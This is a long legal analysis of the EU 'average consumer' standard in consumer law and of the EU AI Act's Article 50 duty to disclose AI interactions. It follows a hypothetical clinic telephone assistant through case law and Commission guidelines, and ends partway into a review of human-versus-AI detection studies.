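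The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, when its official record listed no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In a final statement, the FTC would tell businesses how it intends to apply the existing test, but it would not create new legal obligations. A court could still disagree with the FTC about what a reasonable consumer would understand.

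## Who is the average consumer in European law?

European courts use the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, as the benchmark for judging whether an advertisement, label or sales practice is misleading. The Court of Justice of the European Union developed this benchmark, and EU legislators later adopted it in consumer law. The cases behind it are about ice cream, eggs, face cream and shoes. None involves a machine that is mistaken for a person, but they show how much knowledge and attention a European judge may expect of the public.

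Most of these cases began as questions from national judges. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts. As a result, the Court often hints at an answer without deciding whether a particular package or practice was misleading.

### Ice cream, eggs, face cream and shoes

The standard grew out of trade disputes. A country that bans a package as misleading may also keep out goods that its neighbors allow, so the Court had to decide how gullible a consumer each country could protect.

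In the Court of Justice's *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln e.V. v Mars GmbH* (1995), a German association tried to stop Mars from selling ice-cream bars in wrappers marked "+10%". Mars imported the bars from France, and during a short European campaign each one really was 10 percent bigger. But the colored band with the mark covered more than 10 percent of the wrapper, and the association argued that shoppers would expect a larger increase. The Court disagreed. "Reasonably circumspect consumers may be deemed to know", it said, that the size of such a mark need not match the size of the increase. It cited no evidence of what shoppers actually thought. The case has become a standard reference in the law of unfair commercial practices, according to Purnhagen and van Herpen (2017), in *Can Bonus Packs Mislead Consumers?*

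Three years later, the Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky v Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998) set out the full formula. A German company sold eggs as "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and enclosed a leaflet praising the hens' feed. The six cereals made up only 60 percent of that feed, and a German appeal court found that the packs implied they made up all of it. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence that anyone would be misled. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to find out what real consumers expected or could apply an objective idea of a purchaser.

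The Court answered that judges must consider the "presumed expectations" of an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. It had done so in earlier cases without ordering a survey, and national courts should generally be able to do the same. A judge who has particular difficulty deciding may still commission a poll or an expert report. National law then determines what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban.

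The Court of Justice's *Estée Lauder Cosmetics* (2000) concerned a firming cream with the word "lifting" in its name. A competitor complained that buyers would expect lasting results, like those of surgery. Under German case law, a name was unlawful if it misled roughly 10 to 15 percent of consumers, and the court in Cologne asked whether EU law required a higher share. The Court of Justice set no figure and told the German judges to consider whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave "lifting" a different meaning in Germany, and whether the instructions made clear that the effect was short-lived. It added that, at first sight, the average consumer "ought not to expect" lasting effects from such a cream.

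In *Estée Lauder*, the Court based the test on proportionality, the principle that a restriction must not go further than its purpose requires, and applied it to a case where consumers' mistake could not endanger public health. It did not say what standard would apply if a mistake could. A clinic could therefore rely on the judgment less confidently in a dispute about a patient who described chest pain to an AI assistant they took for a nurse than in a dispute about a booking.

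In the Court of Justice trademark case *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer & Co. GmbH and Klijsen Handel BV* (1999), the maker of Lloyd shoes claimed that buyers would confuse its brand with a rival called Loint's. The Court said that the average consumer normally perceives a mark as a whole and does not analyze its details. It added that consumers rarely compare two marks side by side and have to rely on an "imperfect picture" from memory, and that their attention varies with the type of goods or services.

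These observations apply well to a telephone call. A caller hears one voice, compares it with a vague memory of how receptionists and machines sound, and is usually thinking about the appointment. A court that followed *Lloyd* would not expect the caller to analyze the pauses for signs of a machine.

### Why a judge can decide without a survey

The average consumer is a *normative* standard, meaning it includes a judgment about how careful people ought to be. The EU's main consumer law on misleading sales methods is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to recital 18, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the directive's reasons, the average consumer test is not statistical. National courts and authorities must use their own judgment, taking into account the case law of the Court of Justice, to determine how the average consumer would typically react.

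Sixty of every 100 callers take the flawed version of the clinic's assistant for a receptionist. A court that applied the old German threshold would find the call misleading, because 60 percent is far more than 15. A judge who follows recital 18 would take the survey into account and could reach the same result, but could also decide that a reasonably observant caller would have caught the slips.

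The drawback of this discretion is that two judges could hear the same recording and expect different things of the caller, without either making an obvious legal error. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on European consumer law, accepts this as part of a judge's role. It argues that judges ultimately have to decide how much protection consumers should get, and that behavioral data cannot settle that question.

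### The average consumer in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The directive uses the average consumer as the standard for deciding whether a practice is misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair. A practice can be misleading even if every statement in it is correct, and a business can mislead by leaving out important information or giving it unclearly or too late. But the practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made, such as buying it, paying for it or keeping it.

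That last requirement resembles materiality in American law. If a patient would have booked the same paid consultation knowing that the assistant was an AI, the clinic's practice may not be unfair under these rules.

The directive adjusts the benchmark for particular groups in two ways. Under Article 5(2), if a business directs a practice at a group, a court considers the average member of that group. Article 5(3) protects people who are especially vulnerable to a practice or product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, even if the business did not target them. It applies if the practice is likely to distort the behavior of only a clearly identifiable group of such people, in a way that the business could reasonably be expected to foresee.

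| Situation | Whose reaction counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The practice reaches the general public | The average consumer | A clinic takes calls from anyone in town |
| The business targets a group | The average member of that group | A clinic promotes its telephone line to retired people |
| The practice foreseeably affects only a vulnerable group | The average member of that group | Most callers notice the assistant's slips, but patients with hearing loss cannot |

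In the last example, the average caller would recognize the AI, so the ordinary benchmark would not protect the patients with hearing loss. Article 5(3) could protect them, but someone would have to show that the clinic should have foreseen the problem and that failing to recognize the AI was likely to affect their decisions. Even then, the law would judge the case by the average patient with hearing loss, not the most trusting one.

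Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as giving consumers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. A court can find these practices unlawful without assessing how the average consumer would react to them.

### When correct information does not cure a misleading impression

The early cases gave businesses a fairly safe defense, because the Court tended to assume that interested shoppers would read the facts if they were on the package. A dispute about tea weakened that defense in 2015.

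The German company Teekanne sold a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure". According to the British law firm Mills & Reeve, the package showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, advertised a raspberry-vanilla taste and carried a seal reading "only natural ingredients". The tea contained no raspberry or vanilla, which a shopper could have discovered by reading the accurate list of ingredients.

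The Court of Justice held in *Teekanne* (2015) that a food label can be misleading even when its ingredient list is accurate. The court's press release, *The labelling of a foodstuff must not mislead the consumer* (2015), explains that even a comprehensive list may not be enough to correct a false impression created by the rest of the label. American courts reach much the same result when they judge a mailing by its net impression and refuse to excuse it because of its small print.

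*Teekanne* doesn't make every such package unlawful, since the Court said only that the list *may* fail to correct the impression. The Court was also interpreting a rule on food labels, not the 2005 directive. Still, its reasoning would count against a clinic that mentions its AI assistant in its website's terms and then has "Anna" answer the telephone. After *Teekanne*, the clinic cannot count on a court to assume that a reasonably observant caller has read the terms.

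### What the Court held about cognitive biases

In 2022 an Italian court asked whether the average consumer was too rational to be realistic. The case concerned Compass Banca, a bank that offered personal loans together with optional insurance against risks that had no necessary link to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that presenting the two together made them look inseparable, and objected that customers signed both contracts without a pause. It had asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank refused and offered other measures, which the authority rejected. In 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

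In the bank's appeal, Italy's Council of State asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on *bounded rationality*, the theory that people decide with limited information, attention and memory. One effect of these limits is *framing*, where the way a choice is presented changes what people choose.

In *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the existing definition of the average consumer, which still allows that a person's ability to decide "may be impaired by constraints, such as cognitive biases" (English text as quoted in *Who is the average consumer?*).

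The Court requires more than a risk that a practice will trigger a bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would affect a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person so strongly as to materially distort their behavior. An authority therefore has to connect the bias to the practice and to the decision that consumers made, not just cite general psychological research.

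The Court left the Italian judges to decide whether Compass Banca had acted unfairly. It held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive, and that a framing effect alone does not amount to pressure on the customer. The practice could still be misleading if it made customers think they needed the insurance to get the loan, though the bank maintained that it had told them otherwise. If the judges found the practice unfair, the authority could require a cooling-off period, unless an equally effective measure would restrict the bank less.

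People who hear a fluent, hesitating voice may assume without thinking that it belongs to a person. After *Compass Banca*, a consumer authority could ask a court to take that tendency into account. The authority would need evidence from calls like the clinic's and would also have to show that the mistake changed what callers did.

Commentators disagree about how much the judgment changed. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe it as a "very cautious" adaptation with a high threshold, which national courts are likely to apply differently. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves and partly criticizes it, but thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Both readings are plausible. The Court had already accepted in *Lloyd* that attention varies, and the judgment added a general statement that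 biases can count.

### Is the benchmark realistic?

Critics have long argued that the law's average consumer pays more attention than real people do. If real shoppers skim labels, a judge who applies the formula literally has to imagine someone more attentive than the real average, and people who behave normally lose protection. Hans Micklitz, a scholar of European consumer law, complained in 2012 that the law had moved from protecting the weak to protecting the ordinary informed and attentive consumer. Others have used research on cognitive biases to show that competent adults also make predictable mistakes.

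The criticism has grown stronger as commerce has moved online. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars think the law should treat vulnerability as universal, because digital businesses can infer, amplify or even create weaknesses in their customers. On this view, Article 5(3) is wrong to treat vulnerable people as an exception. *The Steady Creep of an Average* (Luzak, 2020) criticizes the spread of the benchmark to other parts of consumer law, where courts now use it to decide, for example, whether a contract term is transparent.

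Defenders of the benchmark make two main arguments. One is that trade would suffer if every country could protect its most careless shoppers, because a company might need a different package for each market. In the *Estée Lauder* case, the seller of the cream complained that it would have to repackage its product for Germany alone, although no other member state had objected to the name. The other argument is about personal responsibility. Advocates general, who advise the Court before it rules, have explicitly linked high expectations of consumers to consumers' responsibility to inform themselves and beware of unfair practices.

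*Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, an article written from a German perspective, argues that German courts had underestimated the public by treating the consumer as a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" easily misled by advertising. It favours the European Court's view of the consumer as an attentive buyer and supports giving that buyer plenty of information.

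Much of this dispute is about what the benchmark is for. Evidence that people skim labels is a serious objection if the average consumer is supposed to describe the public, but a weaker one if the purpose is to decide who should bear the consequences of inattention. However, the German article also makes a claim about what real consumers are like, which researchers can test.

Both defenses seem weaker for an AI on the telephone than for a cream. Adding a sentence to a clinic's greeting costs much less than redesigning a package. The appeal to personal responsibility also assumes that a careful person could check for themselves. A shopper can turn a box over and read the ingredients, but a caller who hears the indistinguishable version can only ask and trust the answer.

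Legislation may settle part of the dispute. The European Commission has been considering a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and other problems in online markets. In December 2025, Hinrichs and De Hert wrote that the Act, then still a future law, might give more guidance on consumers' vulnerabilities online. They doubted that the Commission would adopt a more protective idea of the consumer, given the EU's recent turn toward deregulating digital markets.

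### Can the average consumer learn?

The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, and what counts as well-informed can change. In 2015 few people would have expected software to hold a natural conversation on a clinic's telephone line. If everyone comes to expect it, a court may find that the average consumer does too.

None of these judgments rules on whether or how the benchmark should change when the public learns about a new technology. The closest is *Compass Banca*, in which the Court of Justice explained that "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can reasonably be presumed to know, given social, cultural and linguistic factors. The phrase does not cover information specific to the transaction, because the directive requires the business to supply the information consumers need to make their decision.

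This suggests a distinction between *awareness*, knowing that AI systems are in use, and *recognition*, knowing that you are dealing with one. A court could presume that callers know many businesses use AI assistants, but by the same reasoning it should not presume they know that this clinic does.

A judge might nevertheless assume that consumers are more aware than they are. By analogy with *Mars*, a court could say that reasonably circumspect callers may be deemed to know that a natural voice does not necessarily belong to a human. It could say this without a survey, and before most callers had learned it. The Court has since said in *Compass Banca* that judges should also take "more realistic" considerations into account, which gives a consumer authority some basis for objecting.

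Public knowledge can also be out of date. The average consumer in *Lloyd* relies on an imperfect picture from memory, and many callers may remember AI voices as flat and mechanical. They would know about AI and still mistake a warm, hesitant voice for a person because it does not sound like the machines they remember. Social and linguistic factors also affect what people notice. Awareness may spread faster in one country than in another, and a native speaker may catch a misplaced stress that someone who learned the language as an adult would miss.

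As people become more aware of AI, the legal result for the flawed version could change even if the assistant stays the same. A pause that meant nothing to a caller in 2015 may reveal the AI to a better-informed caller. The indistinguishable version makes no such slips, so a better-informed caller can only suspect that it is an AI, and would suspect a human receptionist just as strongly.

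## When does the EU AI Act treat an AI system as obvious?

Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this would be obvious to someone who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the exception, limiting it to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI.

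### Who owes the duty, and when

The duty falls on the *provider*, the business that develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A business that only uses the system is a *deployer*. If the clinic buys its telephone assistant from a vendor, the vendor must build it so that callers learn they are dealing with an AI. Under Korean law, the vendor might have to notify only the clinic. The clinic would become a provider if it developed the assistant in-house, or if it retrained the vendor's system and put it into service under the clinic's name.

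The European Commission sets out four conditions for the disclosure duty: there must be an AI system, its purpose must include interacting with people, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be a human being. The duty doesn't cover a simple rule-based reply because it isn't AI, though Maine's law could cover one that misled people. The duty also doesn't apply when a receptionist reads out an AI tool's suggestions, because the caller is dealing with the receptionist. But a business can't avoid the duty just because an employee could step in.

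The duty protects professionals as well as consumers. If a patient's AI agent calls the clinic to book an appointment, the agent must tell the receptionist that it is an AI and who it is calling for.

Article 50(1) has one other exception, for systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent. The exception does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

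### The status of the guidelines

The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, took comments until June 3 and approved the content of the final text on July 20, but did not formally adopt it then. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, with all language versions available.

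Article 50 therefore took effect before its guidelines did. *Same NPC, different rules* (Lejman, 2026), an article a games industry lawyer wrote after August 2, still described them as awaiting adoption. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, states that the Commission has adopted them and offers 23 language versions. The page gives no separate date for the adoption, which probably happened between early August and early November.

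Even after adoption, the guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Lejman expects national authorities to rely on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

### How a provider shows that its AI is obvious

A provider that wants to use the exception has to "assess and demonstrate" that the interaction is obvious. To leave out the notice, the vendor of the clinic's assistant would need its own evidence, such as recordings or a test with listeners. It could not wait for a regulator to prove that callers were confused.

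In the assessment the European Commission describes, the provider first considers everyone reasonably likely to encounter the system, even if it was designed for a smaller group. For the clinic, that includes an elderly patient, a teenager calling for a parent and a newcomer who speaks the local language poorly.

The provider then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. This standard comes from the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. Under the guidelines, the provider expects less of the average member if children, older people or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience, and may expect more if only specialists can use the system. The provider also considers social, cultural and linguistic factors and the audience's familiarity with AI.

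Finally, the provider asks whether this imagined person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A robotic voice makes that more likely, as do visible mechanical parts on a physical robot. A human-sounding voice makes it less likely. A chatbot's writing style, human profile picture and ability to personalize its replies can also matter.

### "Almost no doubt left"

Much of this was already in the draft (European Commission, 2026). The July text added several statements that make the exception far narrower. Under that text, providers should read the exception restrictively because it takes away people's right to be told.

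The European Commission also states in the July text that people's general awareness that chatbots and agents exist "does not imply that they recognise them in interactions". In its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), ACT, an association of app developers, had asked for examples reflecting that European consumers widely understand that customer service uses conversational AI. ACT still proposed a "help bot" label together with an initial AI disclosure. But a provider could have used the same premise to argue that no disclosure was necessary, and the Commission's statement undercuts that argument.

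Suppose a survey finds that 95 percent of the clinic's patients know that many businesses use AI to answer the phone. Under the guidelines, that would show only general awareness. The vendor would still need to show that patients recognize this particular assistant as AI when it answers.

Under the strictest statement in the guidelines, the exception should apply only if an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt left" about whether they are dealing with an AI or a human. The guidelines justify this standard on the grounds that people find it increasingly hard to tell the difference because of avatars and agents, the anonymity of online contact, and AI's ability to write and interact like a human.

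This phrase concerns how sure a person is, not how many people guess correctly. Suppose 85 of every 100 callers say the flawed version was probably an AI, but most of them add that they weren't certain. The average caller has guessed right but still has a real doubt, so the exception should not apply. A vendor that only asked listeners to choose between "human" and "AI" would miss this doubt, so it would also have to ask how confident they were.

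### When some of the audience is vulnerable

A provider also cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use its system and the public includes vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious". This is difficult to reconcile with the idea of an average person. The European Commission gives children, older people, people with disabilities and people who know little about AI as examples of vulnerable people.

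Suppose 97 of every 100 callers to the clinic's robotic version know at once that it is a machine, while the other three have hearing loss and mistake the flat voice for a tired receptionist. An average caller has almost no doubt, so the vendor needs no notice by that standard, but it does need one under the sentence on vulnerable people.

On the Act's wording alone, the robotic version would probably be exempt, but the guidelines make this much less certain. A literal reading of the guidelines would limit the exception to specialist tools and a few special settings, because almost any service open to the public has some users who are less likely than others to recognize an AI. A cautious vendor would add the notice, which takes a few seconds per call.

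Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects vulnerable groups only under narrow conditions, which the guidelines do not include. The guidelines draw on recital 132 of the AI Act, under which providers should take age and disability into account, but this does not rule out the exception every time a vulnerable person might be listening.

### Are the examples consistent?

The guidelines list systems on both sides of the line.

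| System | Obvious? | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant available only to professional developers | Yes | Developers don't expect a human and easily recognize AI suggestions |
| Internal assistant for trained staff | Yes | Staff know that they are using an AI |
| Diagnostic aid for trained health professionals | Yes | Only specialists use it |
| AI in a home appliance, limited to running the appliance | Yes | It has a narrow function |
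| Character in a single-player video game | Yes, if this is clear to all users | No other human can take part |
| Robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal | No | Its looks and behavior create ambiguity |
| Lifelike avatar or voice in virtual reality | No | Some users may not be able to tell |
| Helpdesk chatbot | No | Users may think that a human wrote its replies |

The workplace examples fit well with the distinction between awareness and recognition. A coding assistant may write exactly like a colleague, but the developer knows that the program they opened is an AI. This counts as recognition because they know it about this particular system, regardless of how the assistant sounds. A clinic could therefore give its doctors a diagnostic aid without a notice but still need one for its telephone assistant.

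The home appliance example is harder to explain because it has no condition about vulnerable users, even though children and people with dementia also live with talking ovens. The best explanation may be that nobody expects to talk to a person through an oven, especially one that talks only about cooking. If so, the Commission is relying on what people expect of the setting, and the sentence about vulnerable users is less absolute than it looks.

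The May draft listed AI-controlled video game characters as obvious without any condition, but listed realistic avatars in virtual reality as not obvious. Video Games Europe (2026), an industry association, asked how the two differed and suggested that users should know just from putting on a headset that they are entering an artificial medium.

A virtual reality headset makes it clear that the surroundings are artificial, but not whether a character is software or another player. The July text therefore limits the example to single-player games in which no other human can take part. It also requires the character's AI nature to be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones, which is a stricter test than the average-person standard. A single-player virtual reality game with a very lifelike character still resembles both an example where the AI is obvious and one where it isn't. Lejman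 concludes that the same character may need a notice in one game and not in another, depending on the audience and the mode of play.

The buyer of a robotic pet presumably knows that it is a robot, but a visitor or a grandchild might not. The robotic pet example therefore makes sense only if the provider has to consider everyone who may foreseeably meet the pet. It also shows that the duty covers AI that can be mistaken for an animal, not only AI that passes for human.

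The helpdesk example is closest to the clinic. It covers chatbots whose replies users "may perceive as human-generated", which would include the flawed and indistinguishable versions if they worked by text. A provider might argue that its chatbot is too clumsy for anyone to mistake for a human, but the provider would have to prove this, and the argument would get weaker as the chatbot improved.

An exemption under Article 50(1) doesn't remove duties under consumer law. The European Commission notes that if a company sells a subscription to an AI companion or a virtual coach, the AI may be an essential characteristic of the service. The company would then have to disclose the AI before the contract binds the consumer, even if it would be obvious in conversation.

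### One notice, reminders and direct questions

If the exception doesn't apply, people must be told clearly that they are dealing with an AI system, no later than their first interaction with it. For phone calls, the European Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone can support the statement but is not enough by itself.

Several common forms of notice are also insufficient alone:

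- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)
- a watermark or other machine-readable mark that users cannot perceive

The clinic's website terms would therefore fail, and so would a greeting from "Anna, your booking assistant".

According to paragraph 40 of the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. Riskier settings are likely to need reminders, including conversations with vulnerable people, long exchanges in which a user may be distressed, AI companions to which users may become attached, and advice on health, money or law. A two-minute call to an AI assistant to book a routine check-up would probably need only one notice. If the assistant spends fifteen minutes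 asking about chest pain and advising the caller whether to go to a hospital, it should probably repeat the notice.

The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, which the draft had only "encouraged" providers to ensure. The duty also applies if the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused. If a caller says, "You're the lady I spoke to last week, aren't you?", the clinic's assistant should correct the mistake. Utah's law, by contrast, requires disclosure in ordinary consumer transactions only after a clear and unambiguous request.

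The Commission also warns against too many notices. People who see the same banner everywhere learn to ignore it, an effect known as *banner blindness*, so notices should be proportionate to the setting. AFME, an association of banks, asked in its *Consultation Response* (2026) whether an agent that works across email, chat and voice should disclose what it is once or at each interaction. The final text partly answers this question. It suggests reminders after an interruption or a change in the system's role, but does not set an interval.

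### Deep fakes and the whole audience

Article 50 uses a different test for deep fakes. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing people, things, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Article 50(4) requires deployers who use AI professionally to disclose that AI generated or altered such content, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

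The definition refers to "a person", without requiring that person to be well-informed, observant or circumspect. Paragraph 115 of the guidelines therefore drops the average-person standard. Deployers have to consider everyone reasonably likely to see the content, and deceiving one part of that audience may be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, had already noted this departure from consumer law.

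Suppose the clinic publishes a video on its website in which an AI-generated doctor recommends a flu vaccine. Ninety percent of viewers notice that the doctor is artificial, but the other 10 percent, mostly older patients, believe she is real. The average viewer would not be fooled, but the clinic would probably still have to label the video because the older patients are a foreseeable part of its audience. If the clinic showed the video only at a closed meeting of specialists, it would have to consider only those specialists, not everyone who might later see a leaked copy.

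The setting can also keep AI-generated content from falsely appearing real. The European Commission does not treat an AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or AI-generated scenery behind real actors in a movie as deep fakes. But an advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is would count as one. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

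The clinic's telephone assistant might fall under both rules. The guidelines count a realistic AI persona and its voice as a "person", and one system can trigger several of Article 50's duties. If Anna's voice is a deep fake, the clinic, as the deployer, would have its own disclosure duty. This remains uncertain because none of the Commission's examples is about a telephone assistant.

The two tests are worded very differently: the obviousness exception depends on how things appear to an average person, while the definition of a deep fake depends on how they appear to anyone in the foreseeable audience. The July guidelines bring the tests closer together in practice. If vulnerable users can prevent a provider from relying on the exception, they influence that test about as much as they influence what counts as a deep fake.

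### What critics object to

Most of the industry criticism responded to the May draft, and much of it concerned deep fakes. The Act's definition refers to "existing" persons and things, but the Commission also includes those that could plausibly exist. Video Games Europe objected that this goes well beyond the definition. EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers, warned that this reading would cover commercial content that deceives nobody and lead to indiscriminate labeling. Broadcasters made a similar complaint about trusted media in a European Broadcasting Union press release, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026).

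The textual objection is serious because an invented doctor is not an existing person. The Commission responds by appealing to the rule's purpose, since a realistic video of an invented doctor can mislead patients as badly as a fake of a real one. The final text added the word "plausibly" but otherwise kept the broad reading.

Other critics found the guidelines too vague or too demanding. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which four technology associations signed, argued that the draft went beyond the Act in several respects and that blanket notices would tire users. It also asked for objective criteria for "sustained or emotionally sensitive" interactions. In comments published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the lawyer Rauer welcomed the explanation of obviousness but thought it would have limited practical use for non-specialists.

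Some requests led to changes in the text. BSA (2026) had sought exemptions for certain business and professional uses, and the July text added internal staff assistants to its examples of obvious AI systems. Video Games Europe had asked for a reference to proportionality, and the final introduction contains one. But on the exception itself, the Commission moved in the opposite direction from what most of these businesses wanted.

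These critics represent or advise businesses that would have to give the notices, so they unsurprisingly worry about too many notices rather than too few. A consumer advocate could object that the provider decides for itself, at least at first, whether its AI is obvious. People who never receive a notice may not know they have grounds to complain, and a regulator may learn of a poor assessment only by investigating.

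AFME asked what happens if a voice assistant starts out sounding robotic and becomes more humanlike as its developer improves it. The guidelines don't answer this directly, but they require providers to keep people informed throughout the system's lifecycle, which suggests that an old assessment isn't enough. If the vendor replaces the clinic's robotic voice with the flawed one overnight, callers should hear a notice the next morning.

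### What the Court of Justice could decide differently

A fined provider could challenge the fine in a national court, which could then ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 50. The Court may well uphold the Commission's restrictive reading, because EU courts often interpret exceptions to protective rules narrowly. The distinction between awareness and recognition also fits *Compass Banca*, where the Court did not presume that consumers know information specific to a transaction.

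The phrase "almost no doubt" has weaker support because it does not appear in Article 50(1). A provider could argue that something can be obvious to a reasonably observant person even if that person would hesitate to say they were certain. The Commission could reply that people who hesitate are exactly those who need the notice.

The guidelines' treatment of vulnerable users is probably the part most open to legal challenge. The Act refers to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and the Court might hold that the guidelines in effect replace this person with the user least able to recognize an AI. It might also ask whether a duty to inform people by their first interaction can justify requiring reminders and answers to later questions. The Commission bases these requirements on the need to keep people informed throughout the interaction, but the deadline in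 Article 50(5) refers only to the beginning.

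## How well can people tell AI from humans?

The European Commission reads the obviousness exception narrowly, in part because people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans. Experiments largely support this. In short text chats, judges do no better than chance at identifying a well-prepared chatbot, and listeners can barely tell good voice clones from recordings of real people. In spoken conversation, however, judges could still recognize most AI speakers in 2025. Nearly all of these experiments told participants to look for AI. Patients who call a clinic aren't told to do so, and the few studies of people who weren't told suggest that they notice AI less often.

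### How to read a detection study

In most of these studies, participants choose between "human" and "AI", so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, which is called the *chance level*. Average accuracy doesn't show how often participants mistake AI for a human and how often they mistake a human for AI. The *hit rate* is the share of AI examples that they correctly call AI, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human examples that they wrongly call AI.

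The hit rate, the share of people who recognize an AI as an AI, means little without the false-alarm rate, the share who mistake a human for one. Suppose 70 of 100 callers say that the clinic's flawed version is an AI, and 65 of another 100 say the same about the human receptionist. Most of the 70 were probably just suspicious, and only the difference of 5 percentage points is evidence that callers can tell the AI from the human.

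In some tests, a judge talks to a human and an AI and has to pick the human. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick each about half the time. Judges who pick the AI far more often than that perceive a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. They compare both with their idea of a human, which real people don't always fit. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a similar effect with faces: earlier research found that people judge some AI-generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real faces.

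### Text conversation

The best-known recent experiment is a Turing test by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted on a split screen with a human and an AI, knowing there was one of each, and after five minutes had to decide which was the human (UC San Diego, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*). The participants were 126 students and 158 people from a paid online panel (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

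Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With the same persona, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers told the models only that they were in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

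The persona worked because judges tended to take small typing errors, gaps in knowledge, and direct, informal answers as signs of a human. A business can choose this style for its chat assistant. If the clinic's vendor writes a detailed persona, patients will have fewer clues that the assistant is an AI than if the vendor leaves the model's usual manner unchanged.

Giving judges more time did not help them much. In a second experiment, with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time. GPT-4.5's result was higher, but both the model and the chat length had changed. LLaMa is the better comparison because it was tested with a persona in both experiments. Judges picked it as the human 56 percent of the time in each, although they had three times as long in the second.

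Real people passed as human more often than GPT-4 in two earlier tests, so GPT-4.5 with a persona overtook them only recently. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-4 with its best instructions passed in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 passed 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent. Judges in the 2024 test met one partner at a time, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from the split-screen test.

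Most of this research is in English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would do better than chance because Finland's language and culture would be harder for a model to imitate. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell AI from humans, but it gives no sign that speakers of a smaller language are less likely to be fooled.

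People are also surprisingly bad at telling from text which human is writing. *Who are you?* (2026) tested ten groups of three students who knew each other well. In each round, one student chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person, and had to pick the one telling the truth. The students chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would produce. Those who chose wrongly still rated their confidence at 72 percent on average. This part of the research involved no AI, but it suggests that people overestimate what they can tell from a short chat.

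### Recorded voices

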